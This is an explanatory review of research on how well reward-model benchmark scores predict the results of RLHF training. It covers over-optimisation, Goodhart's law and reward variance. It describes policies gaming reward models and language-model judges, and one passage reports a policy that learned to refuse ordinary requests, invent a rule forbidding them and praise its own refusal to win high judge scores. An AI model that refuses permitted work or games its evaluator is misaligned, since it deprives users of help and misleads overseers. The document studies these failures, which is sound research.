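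The benchmark did identify the bad reward models. The low-scoring group includes some that the team deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The worst model in the group scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from guessing, and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Another, which scored 41.4, improved the policy, but only to 56.4.

Above that level, policy scores stopped rising much. Among the nine matched reward models with decent scores, the one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy at 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy at 59.8. After PPO, the whole group's policy scores span only 1.2 points. Much of that spread could be chance, since two reward models trained from the same starting point, on the same data and with the same listed settings, led to policies 0.8 points apart. Malik and colleagues note a similar 2024 result from Hamish Ivison and colleagues,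 in which reward models of differing accuracy performed about equally well in PPO.

The three reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and also performed best in best-of-16 sampling. But in PPO, they produced worse policies than any of the other reward models with decent scores. The top scorer, at 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 22.1, slightly worse than guessing, improved it by 0.1.

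A single correlation would be misleading here because it depends heavily on a few poor reward models. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but it falls to 0.21 without the single worst one and to −0.72 without the three that scored poorly. For the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is about 0.65.

The negative figure comes from pooling two different groups, much as in Schultzberg's example of two classes of product change. Matched reward models had middling benchmark scores and produced good policies, while mismatched ones had high scores and produced worse policies. A higher score didn't itself cause a worse policy, but a developer who chose the highest-scoring of the 14 reward models would have ended up with the worst policy.

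Other benchmarks had the same problem. Malik and colleagues ran the 17 reward models through several others, and the scores correlated with those on RewardBench 2 at 0.89 to 0.97. Among the 14 stronger reward models, scores on the original RewardBench and on both halves of PPE correlated negatively with the PPO results. The correlation was −0.81 for the original RewardBench, −0.72 for the correctness half of PPE, and −0.29 for the human preference half.

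### The effect of shared lineage

The effect of lineage is particularly clear in reward models that the team trained from two different starting points, using the same combined preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The reward model that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. One that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.6, and its policy scored 54.5. A second reward model with the same Llama settings scored 72.1, and its policy scored 55.8. Starting from Llama instead of Tulu therefore raised the benchmark score by about four points and lowered the policy's score by about five.

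Ai2 and Meta each trained one of the two starting points from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Both starting points use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model. The team used only reward models with that tokenizer in the PPO experiment because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model from an unrelated family would do even worse.

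The prompts also mattered, but less. Two reward models shared the policy's lineage but were trained only on the Skywork dataset, while PPO used prompts from Ai2's own preference data. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, below all nine policies in the matched group. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

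They also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model family they were built from. They had each reward model rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Qwen, another family of open models. The preference was statistically significant and remained when they separated the reward models by training data. They did not test whether it causes the damage in PPO.

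PPE gives a reason not to treat lineage as a general rule. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes from the same model that Frick and colleagues used as their policy, yet training with it did not improve the policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from an unrelated family, and the policy trained with it scored 28 points higher. Lineage may matter less in DPO, where the reward model only ranks answers from the starting policy. The evidence from PPO comes from only three reward models and one policy.

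### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. They say a developer can use the benchmark to choose a ready-made reward model for best-of-N. For PPO, they recommend using a high-scoring reward model's data and training settings to train a new reward model from the developer's own policy or a closely related model.

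The runs support the part of this advice about lineage, but they give less support to the idea that the benchmark identifies the best recipe. Among the nine matched reward models, the three trained on the combined data had the highest benchmark scores, from 64.9 to 68.5. The other six, trained only on Ai2's data, scored between 49.8 and 60.0. Policies trained with the first group averaged 60.0 and those trained with the second averaged 60.1, so choosing the recipe with the higher benchmark scores would have made almost no difference on average.

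The claim that accuracy is necessary is also imprecise. Only three reward models scored below 49.8, and at least some of them were designed to be bad. The results suggest that a reward model for this policy needed a score somewhere above 41. They don't show that every reward model below that threshold would fail, or give a threshold for other policies.

The team tried various settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training), which may have made the plateau look flatter. If one reward model improves the policy steadily and another improves it briefly before making it worse, their best checkpoints can look the same. A developer who trains for a fixed time might see a larger difference. The team also measured the policies by their average score on skill tests, so the runs don't show whether people would have preferred some of the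 nine policies to others.

### Four policies and three runs each

A larger experiment from April 2026 addresses some of these weaknesses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies (1 to 3 billion parameters) from three model families with each of 13 reward models. They chose the reward models to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and trained the policies with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. They ran each combination three times and averaged the results, for a total of 156 training runs in the main experiment.

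To measure true quality cheaply, they used a gold reward, which is a reward function treated as the truth in the experiment. They chose ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in the PPE experiment, and kept it out of the 13. They measured each reward model's accuracy by its agreement with ArmoRM on the training prompts. This setup strongly favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the benchmark and the outcome shared the same prompts and the same standard of quality.

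Accuracy was still a weak predictor of the improvement in gold reward. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 for all four policies, and some correlations in the experiment were negative. Several adjusted versions of accuracy that Shang and colleagues proposed were also weak predictors, though one of them usually did better than ordinary accuracy. They saw similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used different training prompts, replaced the gold reward, or had a GPT model judge the policies' answers.

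They also calculated regret, the quality lost by training with the most accurate reward model instead of the one that gave the best result. If training with the best reward model raised the gold reward by 0.20 and training with the most accurate one raised it by 0.15, the regret would be 25%. Regret is closer than correlation to what a developer cares about. It can be low even when a benchmark puts most reward models in the wrong order, as long as the benchmark's top choice is nearly as good as the best.

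This experiment shows that the weak relationship in PPO wasn't limited to one policy or one unlucky set of runs. But the policies were small, and the gold reward only roughly tracks human preferences. In PPE, ArmoRM agreed with people on 60.6% of votes.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem in a larger system, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with reward models of several sizes. A higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of general chat. The developers put more weight on how easily a policy could exploit the reward model than on its RewardBench score. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers.

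A benchmark aimed at one purpose may predict results for that purpose better. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both answers are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's wishes. They report that scores on it correlate better with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier personalisation benchmarks do. They used the same lists of users' wishes to build the benchmark and to judge the final answers. This makes the benchmark relevant to the task, but any mistakes in the lists would affect both measurements and could make the correlation look too high.

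### Judges that write out their reasoning

Accuracy seems to be no better a guide for generative reward models. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlations between their accuracy and the results of training with them were 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on three benchmarks.

In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov published a more detailed comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used online DPO to train policies to write stories. In this method, the current policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge picks the better one in each pair. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. It agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it had not seen in training.

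They then trained smaller judges to imitate the gold judge. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the team used the judges to train policies, the gold judge rated the policy from the verdict-only judge higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead was 126 points on an Elo scale, a rating system similar to Arena Scores. The 95% interval excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons, but the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

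The two kinds of judge differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. A second experiment avoids that problem by using one reasoning judge at different stages of training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version. Both versions had the same lineage, size and format, so these can't explain the difference, though the result of a single comparison could be due to chance.

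Large differences in accuracy still mattered. Among judges with 4 billion parameters, training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and both kinds of trained judge produced policies with higher peak ratings than the untrained judges did. But the reasoning judge's benefit did not last. By the end of the run, the policy trained with the trained version had fallen from a peak of 803 to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the untrained version.

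All these ratings depend on the gold judge, which belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share the preferences of the verdict-only ones. To check, Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42 pairs, 17 of 40 in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge's ratings would have predicted about 27 and 33. The gold judge had also given high ratings to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line.

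## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a reward model?

The late collapse of one of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policies is typical of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A benchmark score comes from a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't directly show when over-optimisation will begin. It might still begin later with more accurate reward models, and several experiments have tested this.

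### The gold-reward method

To see when quality starts to fall, researchers have to judge a policy's answers at many points during training, and paying people to do this would be slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Many later experiments follow the same four steps:

1. Choose a large reward model to supply the gold reward, which counts as the truth.
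2. Sample pairs of answers, and label the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the labelled pairs.
4. Optimise a policy against the proxy, and use the gold reward only to measure the policy's answers.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

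Gold scores are easy to obtain, so researchers can track quality throughout a run. They can also optimise a second policy directly against the gold reward and compare the two, which shows how much quality the first policy lost because its reward model was imperfect. This comparison would be impractical with human judges.

Gold-reward experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. For example, when Gao and colleagues used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as a prompt, the gold model scored "A sponge" 0.48 and a long-winded description of a pothole 0.55. The two models may also share mistakes, since both are language models trained in similar ways. The experiments can therefore compare proxies against a known standard, but they can't show at what point people would start to find the answers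 worse.

### A curve that rises and falls

Gao and colleagues optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using best-of-N in some experiments and PPO in others. They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

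Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain in quality and $\beta$ the loss that builds up with distance. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. The second formula has infinite slope at zero distance, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small distances.

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the slope of the best-of-N curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, where the gold reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$. Because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-N reaches at about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain is already 0.99 with 16 answers, and it falls to 1.16 with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$.

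Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so over-optimisation did less damage. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes. The formula therefore gives large and small reward models nearly the same gain at a KL divergence of 1, with the differences growing as the policy moves further from its starting point. A short training run could fail to show which reward models would hold up better under further optimisation.

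More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs hardly did better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their suspicion that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. This result is mildly encouraging for benchmarks.

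### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals true quality plus random error. The highest-scoring answers are partly good and partly lucky.
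- **Extremal:** optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's rule no longer holds. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and the proxy may go on rewarding length beyond it. Sodium fluoride did something similar when it made bones denser but brittle.
- **Causal:** the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. HDL cholesterol seems to have misled doctors in this way.
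- **Adversarial:** the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for this.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to extremal effects. Purely regressional error, at least when it is normally distributed, slows the gain in quality but never reverses it.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

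In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (first released in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues used the gold-reward method to test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising a policy against it.

The team trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 105,000 preference pairs. They swapped the better and worse labels in a different share of the pairs for each reward model. They then optimised the same Llama model against each reward model, once with best-of-N (up to 1,280 answers per prompt) and once with PPO without a KL penalty. Each reward model was used in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations from only ten policies per method.

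Accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy put in the same order as the gold model. The outcome was the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J^*(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

$J^*$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were optimised against the proxy and the gold model. If optimising against the gold model raises gold reward by 2 points and optimising against the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better.

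| Accuracy as a predictor of the outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the most accurate proxy leads to the best policy, 1/2 if its policy comes second, and so on. An average of 0.52 is about the same as if that policy always came second out of nine. Accuracy was therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of quite different quality.

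These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts a policy's performance. Randomly flipped labels are a simple kind of error, and the gold model and proxies had the same architecture, training prompts and answers. The 90 combinations also share ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would. When the team instead varied the amount of training data, the correlation for best-of-N was much lower than when they varied the language model behind each proxy. They suggest that the proxies trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar to one another.

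### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues used RewardBench prompts both to measure accuracy and to judge the policies. A developer's users will ask different questions, so they had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts. As that share grew, the correlation between accuracy and policy performance changed little for best-of-N but weakened steadily for PPO.

The subject of the prompts mattered in a similar way. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while accuracy on any other category correlated with those results at 0.34 or less. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy on mathematics prompts and results on mathematics was only 0.15. The team suggests that PPO training on one type of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

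In this experiment, taking a test's answers from the policy that the developer intends to train did not consistently make the test work better. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs of a very good answer and a middling one best predicted PPO results. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-reward answers, so the reward model has to be right about the best ones.

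Using five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation of accuracy with the outcome, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt usually worked better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test grew. Ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When the number of comparisons was fixed, the extra answers helped a little for best-of-N and not noticeably for PPO.

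### When the noise equals the signal

Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would mean if regressional error were the only problem. Suppose that an answer's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The share of any gain in reward that is real is then

$$s = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

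They calculated the corresponding accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

If the noise is as large as the signal, $s$ is one half. The arcsine of $\sqrt{1/2}$ is $\pi/4$, so the accuracy is 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%. A reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly would give a policy two points of reward for every point of real improvement.

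| Accuracy | Share of the reward gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In the earlier example of choosing among 16 answers with equal noise and signal, the real gain was 1.25 points. Choosing by true quality would have gained 1.77 points, so the normalised drop ratio is 1.25/1.77, or 0.71.

In this idealised world, accuracy would be an excellent surrogate because it would fix the ratio exactly, and quality would never fall, however hard one optimised. Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results included clear exceptions. When the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly dropped for any proxy as the number of answers increased. When the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward eventually declined for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those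 in the first case.

Unlike the errors in the model, real errors are not normally distributed and depend on the answer. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns a huge reward for poor work, the trick appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so it can lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The chance that at least one answer to a prompt contains the trick is 1.6% among 16 answers and 63% among 1,000, and the reward model will select an answer with the trick whenever one appears. Reinforcement learning goes further, because each time the trick is rewarded, the policy becomes more likely to use it again.

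### Optimisation as a dose

A drug that is safe at a low dose may be harmful at a high one, and a trial at the low dose won't reveal this. The amount of optimisation against a reward model is like the dose. In the next example, reward model P has the curve from the earlier calculation ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$), and reward model Q has a curve that rises faster but is more fragile ($\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 0.3$).

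| Answers per prompt | Distance $d$ | Gain with P | Gain with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.79 |

A benchmark that rated Q above P would look valid in a best-of-16 experiment but would lead to the wrong choice of reward model for best-of-1,000. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2 using best-of-16, so their result supports using the benchmark at about that amount of optimisation.

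In an experiment from May 2026, differences between reward models appeared when policies were optimised harder against them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained three ordinary reward models on the same human comparisons, each judged by several annotators. One learned from the share of annotators who preferred each answer, another learned only from the majority verdict, and the third predicted both an average reward and a variance for each answer. A larger reward model with 13 billion parameters supplied the gold reward.

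| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | similar | no rapid decline |
| Trained on majority verdicts | 75.9% | 57.1% | similar | declined quickly |
| Predicts average and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | similar | declined quickly |

The best-of-N test did not predict the difference. Of the three reward models, the only one that avoided a rapid decline had the lowest RewardBench score. It ranked first on the human-vote half of PPE, but by only about two points, and with three reward models the right order could easily be luck.

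Fang and colleagues mainly studied their own method, which adds rough quality labels for single answers. Its three versions scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench and remained stable in PPO, so the benchmark scores correctly indicated their stability. Training on vote shares also produced smaller reward gaps than training on majority verdicts. Accuracy does not measure the size of these gaps, although the spread of rewards can affect training.

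### Measuring and limiting the dose

KL divergence is the usual measure of how hard a policy has been optimised, but it is only a reliable comparison within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in quality. A policy can change in many ways that have nothing to do with reward, and all of them add to the divergence. This weakens Frick and colleagues' argument that best-of-32 is comparable to PPO because the two have similar KL divergence. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy reward.

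Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a dose a given amount of preference data can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence, they find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

This formula combines two limits. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that moves by $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average. The other limit comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of that many is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ above average. Moving the policy beyond that point brings no reliable benefit.

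The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows very slowly with data. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\ln M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the greatest possible gain by only about 41%. The proof assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest, whereas a real reward model generalises. But the formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula describes a gain that levels off, so it doesn't predict how far quality will fall if training continues.

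Developers can also make a reward model safer for a given amount of optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-reward experiment with openly available models and made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five copies of each proxy with different random seeds. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five.

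With either rule, best-of-N showed no over-optimisation even with 12,500 answers per prompt. PPO still over-optimised somewhat, but a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented this. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality. The amount of optimisation that is safe thus depends on how a developer uses the reward model as well as on the model itself. A benchmark validated on runs with a single reward model may not predict the results of runs with five.

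Gao and colleagues had found the KL penalty less useful. In their PPO runs, it had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve gold reward at any given KL divergence, though they warned that this might depend on the settings.

Another option is to update the reward model while the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold reward. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, avoid the need for new labels by feeding the policy's internal activity into the reward model and retraining a small part of it at every step. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points compared with ordinary RLOO training. When the reward model is updated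 during a run, a benchmark score obtained beforehand applies only to the initial version.

### Policies trained against language-model judges

Recent experiments show the same problem with language models as judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using 12 pairings of policy and judge. Each judge was given the policy's solutions but not the correct answers. The table shows three judges from one model family, each used to train the smaller policy for 150 steps. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so it is close to pairwise accuracy.

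| Size of judge | AUC before training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Policies tended to fool more accurate judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and how deeply the policy came to fool it was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But even the best judge only prevented harm, and no pairing improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average at any stage of training.

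Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with a perfect reward, though it didn't have the steep losses seen with weak judges.

Wang's study used only general-purpose models as judges, without further training. Accuracy may be a worse guide when developers train their judges. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy before training did not predict whether policies would exploit its flaws.

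Reward models that score each step of a solution have similar weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a policy's reward from one such model rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while its accuracy stayed near zero. Rephrasing a trained policy's solutions without changing the reasoning lowered the reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The reward had been 0.25 before training, so a little over 40% of the gain came from style. Because accuracy was near zero throughout, these runs show that reward can rise without any improvement, but not how much the same reward would damage a capable policy.

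### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that were almost equally accurate. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model that reasons before giving a score. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

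| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold reward of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| The same, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, own reasoning | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | became very high |
| 8 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | became very high |

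Agreement hardly distinguishes the judges that led to high gold rewards from those that didn't. The judge with the highest agreement led to over-optimisation, while a much smaller one with lower agreement did not. Among the judges that gave only a score, larger ones let the gold reward peak higher and fall later, but it eventually fell with all of them.

Liu's better policies came from judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, which seems to contradict Raychev and colleagues, who got better policies from verdict-only judges. But in both experiments, the most successful judges were those that worked most like the gold judge, which reasoned first in Liu's experiment and gave only a verdict in Raychev's. The results may therefore reflect the choice of gold judge more than the value of reasoning.

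Liu and colleagues then read the answers that had received high gold rewards. One policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. They checked more than 100 of its answers and found this pattern consistently. This is close to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues had thought was beyond the capabilities of 2022 models.

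The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. The policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to add rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

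## Why can a more accurate reward model be a worse teacher?

Over-optimisation happens when a policy moves too far towards whatever its reward model favours. A policy can also move too little, hardly improving even though its reward model ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to low reward variance, which means that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce.

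### How low variance slows training

For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled independently. Unlike accuracy, variance depends on the size of the gap between scores, and on which answers the policy tends to write.

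Consider a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each possible answer, where a higher number makes the answer more likely. Policy-gradient training without a KL penalty changes the number for answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

Training has little effect on an answer if its score is close to average or if the policy seldom writes it. So when all the likely answers score about the same, training has little effect on any of them. For this simple policy, the slope of the training objective can't exceed the square root of the reward variance, so the objective is nearly flat when the variance is low.

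A real language model's parameters affect many answers at once, which makes the mathematics harder. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount is at least

$$t \ge \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $V$ is the starting policy's average reward variance over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and how strongly the policy responds to changes in its parameters. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.

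The proof also shows that the slope changes slowly when the variance is low. Without this step, a slope that starts flat could become steep soon after training begins. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, because the bound gives only a minimum time. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse by showing that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. But this improvement is in the reward model's score, and quality may not improve with it.

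### One ranking, two sets of gaps

In this invented example, two reward models rank three answers in the same order but separate them differently.

| Answer | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Probability under a strong policy | Probability under a weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49% | 2% |
| Middling | −0.9 | 0.9 | 49% | 49% |
| Poor | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2% | 49% |

Both reward models are 100% accurate, and their scores cover the same range. The strong policy has to learn to prefer good answers to middling ones. Model 1 scores good answers 1.9 points above middling ones, which gives the policy a reward variance of 0.91. Model 2 scores them only 0.1 points higher, which gives a variance of 0.08. Under the formula for the simplified policy, one update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of the good answer from 49% to 70% with model 1, but only to 50% with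 model 2.

For the weak policy, which mostly writes middling and poor answers, model 2 is the better teacher. One update with model 2 cuts the probability of the poor answer from 49% to 28%, while one with model 1 cuts it only to 48%. A benchmark that scores reward models without reference to a policy ranks them the same way for both developers, so it can't identify the better model for each.

Razin and colleagues proved general versions of both results for policies with a separate parameter for each answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise true quality by a given amount, and an almost entirely inaccurate one with which training achieves the same gain quickly. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a high score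 and ranks nearly all the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%.

The same holds for almost any two levels of accuracy and any choice of test pairs, so better test pairs alone can't make accuracy a measure of how quickly a policy improves. The other theorem concerns two reward models and two groups of starting policies with the same average quality. Under each reward model, one group improves quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, because the model rewards a good answer that only the faster group is likely to write.

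These theorems show that such reward models can exist, but not how common they are. They also concern how long training takes to reach a given improvement. A less accurate reward model may raise quality faster at first and still lead to a worse policy if training continues.

### Why best-of-N escapes the problem

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly will pick the best of the N candidates. In the example, models 1 and 2 would always pick the same answer from the same candidates.

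The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues also used the reward models only to rank answers, so the size of the gaps between scores could not have affected the trained policies. This may be one reason why accuracy predicted the results of that experiment and of Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 tests better than it predicted PPO results among reward models with decent benchmark scores.

### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

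To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts with on-policy pairs from 0% to 100%. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

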